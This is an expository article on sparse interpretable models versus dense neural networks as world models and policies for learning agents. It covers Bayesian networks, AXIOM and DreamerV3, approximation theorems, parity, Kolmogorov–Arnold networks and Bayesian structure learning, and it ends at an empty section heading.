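# Sparse interpretable models and dense neural networks as architectures for learning agents

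## What are the two kinds of model, and where does a learning agent use them?

A learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, observes the results, and adjusts its model so that later actions turn out better. The model is a mathematical object whose numbers change with experience, and designers have two broad ways of building one. A sparse interpretable model consists of nodes that each stand for something a person can name, such as the position of an object, and each node depends directly on only a few others. A dense neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, with links from nearly every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. Its designers choose the number of units and the training method, and training determines what each unit does. Most of today's capable AI systems are built on dense networks or their relatives. Sparse models are appealing because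 a person might be able to inspect the agent, find the faulty part and repair it.

A simple ball game illustrates the difference. A ball crosses a screen in straight lines and bounces off three of the walls. A paddle slides along the bottom edge. At each moment the agent receives the image on the screen and pushes the paddle left, pushes it right, or leaves it alone. It gains a point when the paddle returns the ball and loses one when the ball drops past. The agent starts without these rules.

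Such an agent has up to three parts. Perception turns the image into a compact description of the situation. The world model predicts what will happen next, such as where the ball will be or whether a point will follow, including the effects of the agent's own actions. The policy maps the situation to an action. Some agents have no world model and choose actions directly from pixels. Others store no policy and try out possible actions inside the world model before each move.

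### Bayesian networks and dense layers

The standard sparse model is the Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing into it. For each variable the network holds a table (or a function) that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the entries that apply:

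P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Giving each variable its own small table greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no variables describe the ball game ("the ball is moving down", "the ball is left of the paddle" and so on). A single table for all of them needs a probability for each of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and all but one of these are free, since they must add up to one. If each variable has at most three parents, its own table has at most 2³ = 8 rows. Each row has one free number, because the probability of "no" follows from that of "yes", so the 20 tables hold at most 160 free numbers. This reduction depends on the assumption that variables with no arrow between them have no direct influence on each other. If that is false, no choice of numbers in the tables can correct the error.

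A dense layer takes a list of numbers x and produces another list y:

y = s(Wx + b)

Here W is a grid of weights, one for each input-output pair, b is a list of constants, and s is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, for instance one that sets negative values to zero. A layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs has 400 weights and 20 constants. Several layers in a row make a dense network, whose units don't represent anything before training. A large enough network of this kind can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired.

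Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is, such as the squared distance between the predicted and the actual position of the ball. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The procedure repeats over many examples. Units in the middle layers have no correct answers of their own to compare with, so the calculation starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, a method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, set out in the 1980s. A Bayesian network can learn more simply in easy cases. If the agent observes all the variables, it can fill in the tables by counting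 how often each outcome followed each combination of parents.

### The same agent built twice

Two published agents that learn video games from pixels are examples of the two designs. *AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES and several universities, describes a sparse agent of the same name. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, describes DreamerV3, a dense agent made entirely of neural networks.

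Perception in AXIOM starts from five numbers per pixel, three for colour and two for place. The program assigns each pixel to one of a set of slots, and each slot is an object with a position, a colour, and a width and height. In the ball game one slot would be the ball and another the paddle. DreamerV3 passes the image through an encoder network, which turns it into a list of discrete codes. Nobody decides what a code stands for. Training shapes the codes by two demands: another network must be able to redraw the image with their help, and the world model must be able to predict them. (For images the encoder uses convolutional layers, which link each unit only to a small patch of the layer below. They are not dense in the strict sense, though nearly all the weights they have are nonzero.)

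The world models differ more sharply. In *AXIOM* each object moves according to one of a stock of linear rules, new state = D × old state + b, and a switch variable picks the rule; its designers give "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples. The setting of the switch depends on a short list of things, among them the object's own position, the identity and distance of the nearest other object, and the agent's action. Stripped to the bone, a model of this kind for the ball game might read:

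P(mode, ball′, paddle′, point | ball, paddle, action) = P(mode | ball, paddle) × P(ball′ | ball, mode) × P(paddle′ | paddle, action) × P(point | mode)

The prime marks the next moment, and the mode is free flight, wall bounce, paddle bounce or miss. Each factor can be put in a plain sentence. For example, the paddle's next position depends only on its current position and the agent's action. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, makes the same point with the game of pool. A simple equation describes the ball's motion on the open table, and a discrete variable switches to a different equation when the ball reaches a wall.

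DreamerV3 keeps a long list of numbers, h, and updates it at each step from the previous h, the previous codes and the last action. Other networks predict the next codes, the reward and whether the game continues. The world model's loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the actual image, reward and continuation. The second measures the gap between the codes the model predicted before the image arrived and the codes the encoder produced from it, and this term trains the predictor. The third measures the same gap but trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict, and it has a tenth of the second term's weight. After enough training on the ball game, the fact that balls bounce off walls would be spread over many weights, with no table entry that a person could look up.

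Hafner and colleagues train the policy, an actor network that chooses actions, on 16-step sequences that the world model generates. A critic network estimates the reward still to come after those 16 steps. During play, the agent draws its action directly from the actor and does not look ahead. AXIOM stores no policy in this sense (its designers use the word for a candidate sequence of actions). At each step it samples up to 512 sequences of 32 actions and runs them through its world model. It scores each sequence on its expected reward and on how much the agent would learn about the game, then takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. A stored policy can also be sparse. For the ball game, it might consist of three rules, one of which is "if the ball will land to the left of the paddle, push left".

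The two designs are more alike than this suggests. Written as equations, DreamerV3 is also a graph with few arrows, in which h depends on the previous h, codes and action, the reward depends on h and the codes, and so on. It is hard to read because each node is a long list of unnamed numbers and dense networks compute the links. Da Costa claims that the building blocks of his sparse models are readable as long as nobody puts neural networks inside them to handle nonlinear behaviour. Designers can also combine the two, for instance by using a dense network to find the ball and the paddle and passing their positions to a readable policy.

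### Three senses of "sparse"

The word "sparse" has at least three uses in this field, and writers do not always say which they mean. In a sparse graph, each variable has few parents. Weight sparsity means most entries of the weight matrix W are exactly zero, so each unit has few connections. Activation sparsity means only a few units are active on any one input, however many connections they have.

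A model can have one kind of sparsity without the others. The factored model of the ball game is a sparse graph, but all its variables are always active because the ball and the paddle have a position at every moment. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with both sparse weights and sparse activations. In the sparsest model, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4.

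Mixture-of-experts models are the usual source of confusion about which models count as sparse. They divide parts of a network into many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each input, which saves computation. Their activity is sparse, so people often call them sparse models, but Gao and colleagues count them as dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

### Local and distributed codes

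These senses leave open what a node represents, a question that goes back to the neural-network research of the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two ways for a network to represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

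Three researchers who preferred the alternative gave a fair account of the case for local codes. They said that local codes are easy to understand and build because the wiring has the same structure as the knowledge. A single unit can also be given a name, and facts about one thing do not interfere with facts about another, which helps when the things are unrelated.

Hinton and colleagues argued mainly from efficiency. Their example was the position of a dot in a plane, which could equally be the ball on the screen. Suppose small squares that do not overlap cover the screen, and each has its own unit. With n units, the number of positions that the code can distinguish along a line across the screen grows only as the square root of n, so 1,000 units give about 32. Suppose instead that each unit has a large circle, placed at random, and that the circles overlap heavily. The code changes whenever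 the ball enters or leaves a circle, and a line across the screen passes through more circles when they are larger, so the number of distinguishable positions grows as n × r, where r is the radius. If the radius is a tenth of the screen's width, the line passes through about 200 of the 1,000 circles and crosses each boundary twice, which gives about 400 positions. The whole set of active circles locates the ball precisely, even though each circle locates it only roughly. Hinton and colleagues note that the method breaks down when many things crowd together, and that the circles should be roughly no wider than the spacing between things present at the same time.

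They also claimed that things with similar patterns share what the network learns about either of them, so a new fact about chimpanzees automatically changes its output for gorillas. Another claimed benefit was that damage does limited harm. In one simulation, a network learned to connect 20 written words with their meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words, and it was right 99.9% of the time. When the researchers removed one intermediate unit, the network made slightly more errors on several words but typically did not lose any word entirely. In 10,000 tests with a missing unit, it failed 140 times.

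They also thought one system could combine both approaches. They expected a large system to have separate modules for different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each, which they described as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". DreamerV3 fits that description quite well.

### Four properties that come apart

People who argue about sparse and dense models tend to treat four properties as one: few links, one meaning per node, ease of reading the whole model, and the power to represent anything. It is unsafe to assume, as they usually do, either that a sparse model has only the first three properties or that a dense network has only the fourth.

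Having few links between nodes does not guarantee that each node has one meaning. Gao and colleagues isolated the 12 nodes that one of their models uses to decide whether to close quoted text in a program with a single or a double quotation mark. They checked what those nodes responded to across the full range of training text and found that only some had exactly one meaning. Sparse activity does not guarantee it either. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how trained networks compute, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude that sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability. They note that a method that looks for sparse components can find one for "begins with e, except *elephant*", which is sparser than "begins with e" but no clearer.

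A model can be hard to read as a whole even if each of its nodes has one meaning. A Bayesian network with 10,000 well-named variables, nearly all with three parents, has close to 30,000 links, which is more than anyone can hold in mind at once. Hinton and colleagues raised a subtler difficulty about networks that a researcher wires by hand with one unit per concept. Researchers easily feel that they understand such a network because they put in every connection themselves, but if its behaviour comes from all the units interacting at once, that understanding "can often be illusory".

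Density does not make a model powerful, either. Without the nonlinear function s, a dense network's layers, however wide, reduce to a single linear map, which cannot reproduce even one bounce off a wall. AXIOM reproduces bounces with linear rules by switching from one rule to another at the moment of contact. Da Costa proposes to extend this approach much further. He argues that with enough linear pieces, a sparse model could approximate almost any nonlinear motion and stay readable, though he leaves the limits of the approach to future work.

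## Can a sparse model represent as much as a dense one?

Da Costa's plan to build curved motion out of linear pieces is a conjecture about sparse models. For dense networks, mathematicians proved the corresponding claim in 1989. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output:

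G(x) = α₁ s(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + α_N s(w_N · x + b_N)

Here x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and N is the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit is an ordinary dense unit with weights wⱼ and constant bⱼ, and αⱼ is its weight in the output. Cybenko let s be any continuous function that tends to 0 for very negative inputs and to 1 for very large ones. He proved the universal approximation theorem: for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x.

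A bounce is not continuous, because the ball's velocity reverses in an instant. Cybenko also proved a weaker guarantee for functions that jump between a finite number of values. A continuous network has to be wrong somewhere near a jump, but the inputs on which it errs can occupy as small a total volume as desired.

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the choice of s hardly matters. Any bounded function that is not constant works if the error is measured on average, and if the function is also continuous, the error can be made small everywhere at once. He concluded that the power comes from the layered architecture. Some functions do not work. For example, if s is a polynomial of degree d, a network with one hidden layer can produce only polynomials of degree d or less, however many units it has. The function that sets negative values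 to zero, max(0, x), is unbounded, but Hornik's argument extends to it because subtracting a shifted copy gives max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which is bounded and not constant.

The theorem does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction, so it does not show how large a network needs to be. He suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The theorem also assumes that f is known at every point, whereas an agent sees only a finite number of examples. Even if good weights exist, gradient descent may not find them. Hornik wrote that the architecture gives networks the potential to be "universal learning machines", but he proved only what they can represent, not what they can learn.

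Universality is also easy to achieve. A lookup table can divide the range of each input into k intervals and store one output value for every combination. If the intervals are small enough, the table approximates any continuous function of those inputs. A Bayesian network contains such a table if its output node has all the inputs as parents. But with n inputs the table has kⁿ entries, which is 100 million for eight inputs and ten intervals each. A useful comparison of sparse and dense models therefore has to include the number of nodes, weights and table rows.

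### The parity of 20 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. If a Bayesian network has 20 nodes for the bits and one for their parity, the parity node needs all 20 as parents, because changing any bit changes the parity. Its table therefore has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. With only three parents, its predictions would be no better than chance.

If the designer can add intermediate nodes, the first node can take bits 1 and 2 and hold their parity. The next takes that result and bit 3, and so on, until the nineteenth node holds the parity of all 20 bits. Each node has two parents, so its table has four rows, and the whole chain has 19 × 4 = 76 rows. Each node also has a plain meaning, which is that the number of ones so far is odd.

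A dense network can also solve the problem compactly. It needs 20 hidden units, each connected to every bit, where unit k switches on if at least k of the bits are ones. The output adds the units with alternating signs, starting with plus, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The hidden layer has 400 weights, and its units are as easy to name as the nodes of the chain, even though the layer is fully connected.

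So sparse models gain power by adding nodes. But the data contain only the 20 bits and the answer, and the learner has to invent the 18 nodes in between. Parity makes this especially hard. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the parity of any 19 or fewer of them is statistically unrelated to the answer. Adding the correct first node, the parity of bits 1 and 2, therefore doesn't improve the learner's predictions, so the learner has no evidence that the node is worth keeping. In most real problems, the data provide more evidence about the intermediate nodes, but searching over possible nodes and links is still the main practical obstacle for sparse learners.

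### Da Costa's stock of building blocks

A designer can make the search easier by fixing in advance which parts the learner may use. Da Costa set four requirements for a family of Bayesian networks restricted in this way. The family must be expressive enough to approximate the relevant interactions between an agent and its surroundings, and coarse enough for an agent to search. Each network must be interpretable and support fast action, perception and learning.

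His basic part is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a situation that changes step by step and that the agent cannot see directly. Two sets of probabilities define it, along with the probabilities of the starting states:

P(next state | state, action) and P(observation | state)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the number of states is finite, the first set consists of one table for each action, with a row for every current state and a column for every next state. The agent keeps a probability for each state. After acting, it updates these probabilities using the table for that action, then reweights them by how likely the new observation is in each state. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the ball being in the left half of a blurred screen, then receives the reading "left", which has probability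 0.8 if the ball is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The new probability that the ball is on the left is 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.90.

Da Costa extends this block in four ways, including temporal and hierarchical depth. Temporal depth is the number of time steps the block covers. Hierarchical depth comes from stacking blocks so that the upper ones describe slower processes. For example, an upper-block state such as "the fast level of the game" can set the conditions for many movements of the ball.

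Factorial depth splits the state into factors that change in parallel, such as an object's position and its colour. With 100 positions and 10 colours, there are 1,000 combined states, so a table of transitions between them has a million entries for each action. If position and colour change independently, two tables with 10,000 and 100 entries are enough.

Generalised depth adds velocity, acceleration and higher rates of change to the state. The position of a ball alone does not determine where it will be next, since it could be moving in either direction. Adding its velocity to the state restores the Markov property.

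### Linear rules that switch

Tables no longer work for quantities that vary continuously, because the number of states is infinite. Da Costa turns here to an existing model, the recurrent switching linear dynamical system. It has a continuous state x, such as the position and velocity of a ball, and a discrete switch z:

the switch: P(z′ | z, x)

the motion: x′ = A(z′) x + b(z′) + noise

As in AXIOM, the switch picks the linear rule. For example, a pool ball rolling along a line towards a cushion at 100 cm can follow two rules. On the open table, position′ = position + velocity, and the velocity is unchanged. At the cushion, the position stays the same for one step and velocity′ = −velocity. A ball at 95 cm that moves 4 cm per step reaches 99 cm. Another step would take it through the cushion, so the switch changes and the velocity becomes −4. One step later, the ball is back at 95 cm. Both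 rules are linear, but together they produce a path with a sharp corner. The word "recurrent" refers to the arrow from x to the switch, which makes the rule change when the ball reaches the cushion rather than at an unrelated moment. Five rules cover the whole table for a single ball, one for the open table and one for each cushion.

A pendulum is harder to represent because the force on it depends on the sine of its angle, a smooth curve that linear pieces can only approximate. If each piece has width h, the error is at most h²/8, so 23 pieces keep it below 0.01 over a full turn, and 223 keep it below 0.0001. That many pieces is manageable for one angle. But a ball on an uneven table has two numbers for position and two for velocity, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions. Two such balls that affect each other have eight numbers, which gives 100 million regions, as many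 as the lookup table has cells, unless the designer can split the problem into factors.

### What Da Costa argues and what has a proof

Some of this rests on standard mathematics. Matrices can describe every Markov process with finitely many states, and fine enough linear pieces can approximate any continuous curve on a bounded range. But Da Costa offers no theorem for the main claim, that one family meets all four requirements at once. He also says that the switching models he builds on cover only motion whose random disturbances have no memory. Gusts of wind have memory, since a strong push now makes a strong push a moment later more likely. He proposes adding generalised depth to handle such disturbances.

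A longer companion paper, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), calls a space of models universal if it satisfies all four requirements. This definition is much stricter than Cybenko's because it includes readability and speed. The requirements are also hard to satisfy together. For example, probabilistic programs (computer programs that make random choices) can easily express almost anything, but nobody knows how to keep the set of candidate programs small enough to search.

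Da Costa and colleagues give indirect evidence that these models are expressive. They cite a result that models with continuous variables interacting over time can carry out any computation. They also cite almost two decades of work in active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to improve the fit between an agent's model and its observations. Nearly all of that work used stacks of these two kinds of block, discrete and continuous. They concede that this "might be a bias". The work is weak evidence of expressiveness, because modellers tend to choose problems that suit their tools. Da Costa and colleagues expect the current family of models to be insufficient for many purposes.

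### Functions made of small parts

A separate line of theory gives a firmer answer on capacity. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, asked which functions a network can approximate without the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in size as inputs are added. Their main example has eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃( h₂₁( h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₂₂( h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

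There are seven parts, each with two inputs, arranged as a tree. In general let n be the number of inputs and ε the permitted error, and let m measure smoothness: the parts have continuous derivatives up to order m, of limited size. Up to constant factors, Poggio and colleagues give these network sizes:

one hidden layer: ε^(−n/m)

a deep network with the same tree: (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

For n = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.01, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700, ignoring constants. The deep network's exponent contains the number of inputs to each part, 2, instead of the total number of inputs, n.

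The figure for one hidden layer is the best possible for smooth functions in general. But some functions with a tree structure need far fewer units. A shallow network can compute parity, for example, with 20 hidden units. As evidence for the gap between shallow and deep networks, Poggio and colleagues therefore rely on particular functions that mathematicians have proved shallow networks represent inefficiently.

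The result for deep networks assumes that the function is made of smooth parts, each with few inputs, and that the network contains the function's graph, though it may contain other links too. A dense network with enough layers and units contains many sparse graphs, and its designer doesn't need to know which one is right, because training can push the unneeded weights towards zero. But the designer of a sparse model has to choose the graph or search for it.

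Poggio and colleagues use the same result to explain the strength of convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every small patch of the layer below, but according to the theory, its exponential advantage comes from the small size of the patches rather than the reuse of weights.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this structure, which they call compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts that each depend on at most a small constant number of variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a short note that lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, sets out the construction.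 It starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and represents the machine's run as a circuit with one layer for each time step. Gates with at most three inputs are enough, because what happens at one place in the machine's memory depends on only a few neighbouring symbols. Replacing each gate with a small group of neural units turns the circuit into a deep network of polynomial size.

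A dense network can be turned into a sparse graph even more simply. A unit with 20 inputs computes a weighted sum, which a chain of 19 nodes can add up one input at a time, as the other chain did for parity. The last node also adds the constant and applies s. A layer of 20 such units becomes 380 nodes with two parents each. This sparse graph computes exactly what the dense layer computed, but it is no easier to read, because a typical node holds a partial sum, such as the first seven terms of unit 12's sum.

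Sparse graphs can therefore represent whatever dense networks of practical size can, with modestly more nodes, and dense networks can represent whatever sparse graphs can, so universality does not separate the two designs. After training, however, small language models with few nonzero weights predict text less well than dense ones of the same size.

### From existence to learning

Errors can build up along a long chain of parts, and a count of nodes does not measure this. Suppose each part has an error of at most ε and can magnify an error in its input by a factor of up to K. For L parts in a row, Poggio's bound on the total error comes to ε × (1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)). With 19 parts, this is 19ε if K = 1 and 524,287ε if K = 2. This is a worst case, and gates that output exactly 0 or 1 avoid the problem. But in a world model that predicts many steps ahead, small errors in readable parts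 can build up just as errors in a dense network can.

The larger gap is between representing a function and learning it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which implies that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples of inputs and outputs, whether its model is a Bayesian network, a neural network or anything else. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. This is a worst-case result, and researchers have found efficient methods for learning narrower classes of functions. One such class is "staircase" functions, in which a network can learn simple terms first and use them to learn more complicated ones.

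Danhofer and colleagues note that if the learner also sees the intermediate results, it can learn each small part of the problem separately. For parity, a training set that shows the running parity after every bit reduces the task to learning a table with four rows. They suggest that written text often contains such steps, and that this may be part of why language models learn to reason.

Their broader claim, that compositional sparsity explains the success of deep learning, is harder to accept. If every efficiently computable function has the property, the property cannot explain why networks learn some of these functions and fail on others. Danhofer and colleagues discuss two rival accounts. One is that real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input, and the other is that the answer depends on only a few weighted combinations of the inputs. They also leave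 open whether gradient descent finds the small parts without help.

A learner can succeed without finding the parts a person would choose. A chain that computes the parity of 20 bits can take the bits in any order, which gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ different chains, and there are also trees that compute it. All of these are sparse and correct. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open problem which decomposition a network learns. The answer affects readability because the nodes in different decompositions mean different things.

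### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

One recent design tries to get a representation theorem and readable parts together. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that sums and functions of a single variable are enough to write any continuous function of n variables between 0 and 1 exactly:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ), with q from 0 to 2n and p from 1 to n

For eight inputs this takes 17 outer functions Φ and 136 inner functions φ. A person can plot each of the 153 curves, which is desirable in a sparse model, but the curves can be extremely jagged. *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* (Dahmen, 2022) uses the theorem to show that having few inputs per part is not sufficient on its own. The parts must also be well behaved, which is why Poggio and colleagues had to assume smoothness.

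Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), proposed in 2024, use the same idea but not the exact formula. They place a smooth, adjustable curve on every link, their units only add, and they can have more than two layers. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, point out that a KAN layer is still fully connected. A layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs has 400 curves to look at and, with common settings, about ten times as many adjustable numbers as an ordinary dense layer of that shape.

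When Yu and colleagues gave KANs and ordinary dense networks equal numbers of parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight tasks that involved fitting a mathematical formula. With equal computation, the two did about equally well on those tasks. Dense networks did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of eight general machine-learning datasets. Dense networks with the same type of adjustable curve as KANs did as well as or better than KANs on the formulas, so the advantage came from the curves and not from the rest of the design. The researchers also trained KANs and dense networks on handwritten digits in three stages (0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9). By the end, the KANs got none of the digits from the first two stages right, while the dense networks still got between 50% and 75% right. Such forgetting would badly hurt a learning agent that meets new situations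 one after another.

Later comparisons are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 structured datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the dense network was slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster. A physics experiment in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) helps to explain the disagreement. The researchers trained networks to find the lowest-energy form of a particle-like twist in a field. The KAN's energy was 9 × 10⁻⁴ lower than that of a dense network with default settings. The gap shrank to less than 10⁻⁴ when the dense network had a different nonlinear function and a tuned learning rate, and which design did better then depended on whether training was measured in passes or in seconds. Many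 published gaps may therefore reflect tuning as much as architecture. KANs look like a reasonable choice when the target is a compact formula, but there is little evidence that they can replace dense networks elsewhere.

### Names for thousands of nodes

A sparse model can thus match a dense one in capacity by using more nodes, but its readability depends on what the extra nodes stand for. In the pool example, the five rules correspond to real differences in the ball's situation, and "at the left cushion" remains a good name however accurate the model becomes. The 223 pieces of the pendulum's sine curve don't correspond to anything in the pendulum. Each has an exact description, such as "angle between 1.61 and 1.64 radians", but its edges depend on how much error the designer tolerates. With a tolerance ten times smaller, every edge moves and there are about three times as many pieces.

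A designer who adds the sine function to the stock of parts can replace all 223 pieces with one node with an obvious name. So the same motion can be easy or hard to read depending on which parts are available. But a larger stock gives the learner more combinations to search, which is again the tension between Da Costa's first two requirements.

When individual pieces have no names, an engineer can name the whole group instead. They can label it "force at this angle", plot its output against its input and check the curve without looking at any single piece. This works because the group has one input and one output, both with clear meanings, so it would work equally well if the group were a small dense network. With two inputs, the engineer can still inspect a surface. With eight, nobody can check the behaviour by eye, even if every piece inside is linear. For large approximations, then, giving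 each group a few meaningful inputs probably improves readability more than making the links inside it sparse.

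## How can an agent find the right nodes and links?

Even with a fixed stock of parts, an agent has to discover which parts its world calls for and how they connect. This is structure learning, and one reason it is hard is the number of candidates. Mathematicians call the loop-free graph of a Bayesian network a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The number of such graphs on n variables, a(n), follows a recurrence that the mathematician R. W. Robinson published in the 1970s:

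a(n) = Σₖ (−1)^(k+1) × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k), with k from 1 to n and a(0) = 1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k variables that have no parents, and 2^(k(n−k)) is the number of ways to draw links from those k to the rest. The alternating signs correct for double counting. The formula gives 25 graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to score every graph on ten variables.

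The choices are also discrete. A link is either present or absent, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng et al., 2018) notes that finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. At the time, methods that guaranteed the best graph could handle a few dozen variables. Approximate methods could handle thousands, but the popular ones that add links one at a time slowed down badly when variables had many parents.

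Time makes the search easier for an agent. If every arrow runs from the present moment to the next one, loops cannot arise, and the agent can choose the parents of each variable separately. With 100 observed variables and at most three parents each, every variable has 166,751 possible sets of parents. Across all the variables, that is about 17 million sets, which a computer can score one by one.

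An arrow's direction can be harder to determine when the data don't show what came first. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C both imply that A and C are independent once B is known, so observation alone may not tell them apart. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) tested methods on chains of 50 variables, where 50 different graphs imply the same independences. An agent has an advantage because it can act. If C changes when the agent changes A, the arrows do not run from C to A.

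Missing variables are a worse problem. The ball game supplies pixels, and no pixel is "the ball" or "about to bounce". Computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck discusses a similar case in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025). A video of a moving ball doesn't show momentum directly, but physicists use it, he argues, because it gives the model the Markov property. A learner can check whether a candidate hidden variable does the same, but there is no finite list of candidates to go through.

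### Scoring a graph by its evidence

To compare two graphs, a learner needs a score that rewards fit without rewarding every extra link. The standard Bayesian score is the evidence, the probability that a model gave to the data before seeing them, averaged over all settings of its numbers:

P(d) = ∫ P(d | θ) P(θ) dθ

Suppose a lamp in the corner of the ball game is sometimes lit, and the agent must decide whether the lamp affects its chance of returning the ball. A model with no link between the lamp and the return has one unknown probability of a return, while a model with the link has two, one for each state of the lamp. If every value of an unknown probability is equally likely at the start, the evidence from r returns and m misses in a given order is r! m! / (r + m + 1)!.

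Suppose the agent returns 6 of 10 balls with the lamp lit and 5 of 10 with it dark. The evidence is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ without the link and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with it, which favours the simpler model by 1.8 to 1. Comparing best fits would favour the linked model, which makes the data about 11% more probable when both models are tuned to them. An extra parameter can never make the best fit worse. If the agent had returned 9 of 10 with the lamp lit and 2 of 10 with it dark, the evidence would favour the link by 65 to 1.

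Da Costa and colleagues write the logarithm of the evidence as a difference:

log P(d) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is the average log probability of the data under the agent's updated beliefs, and complexity measures how far the data moved those beliefs from where they started. A link is worth including only if it improves accuracy by more than it increases complexity. For large models nobody can compute the integral exactly, so Da Costa and colleagues propose using approximate beliefs to maximise a lower bound on it. They also advise keeping several graphs, because different graphs can have equal evidence and an agent that commits to one is likely to overfit.

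### Adding parts and merging them

The evidence ranks graphs that the learner already has, but the learner needs another way to propose them. One approach adds a part whenever the existing parts explain a new observation badly. In the interview, Beck describes this as sorting, where the learner compares new data with the old data and groups them together if they are similar enough.

In the usual formula, the probability that a new observation joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the probability that it starts a new group is proportional to a fixed number, such as 1. If the agent has seen nine moments of free flight and one wall bounce, the starting probabilities are 9/11 for free flight, 1/11 for a wall bounce and 1/11 for something new. The agent multiplies each by the probability of the latest motion under that option. When the ball first bounces off the paddle,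 the motion is very improbable under both existing rules, so the agent adds a new one.

This procedure tends to create too many parts, because an early coincidence can look like a new kind of event. Bayesian model reduction is a cheap way to remove the surplus. The agent first fits a full model with prior P, its beliefs before the data. It then considers a simpler prior P′, which rules out some of the full model's possibilities, for example by fixing a link at zero or forcing two parts to be identical. If η stands for all the unknowns in the model, the comparison is

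P′(d) / P(d) = average of P′(η) / P(η) over the full model's updated beliefs

A ratio above 1 favours the simpler model. The agent already has every term on the right-hand side, so it can skip the heavy computation of fitting the simpler model.

In the lamp example, the full model has one table row for "lit" and another for "dark", and the simpler prior forces the two rows to be equal. The ratio is then the share of the agent's belief that lies close to equality after the data, divided by the share before. With 6 and 5 returns out of 10, belief near equality grows by a factor of 1.8, so the agent merges the rows. With 9 and 2, it shrinks to about 1/65, so the agent keeps them separate. Calculating the evidence for each model separately gave the same odds.

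Da Costa and colleagues warn that reduction causes overfitting if the agent uses it before it has enough data. They suggest that the agent infer the current state at every observation, adjust the model's parameters after small batches of observations, change its structure after larger batches, and reduce the model only after the largest ones. Reduction can only delete or merge parts of the full model, so it cannot add a variable that the full model lacks.

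### Theory-based reinforcement learning

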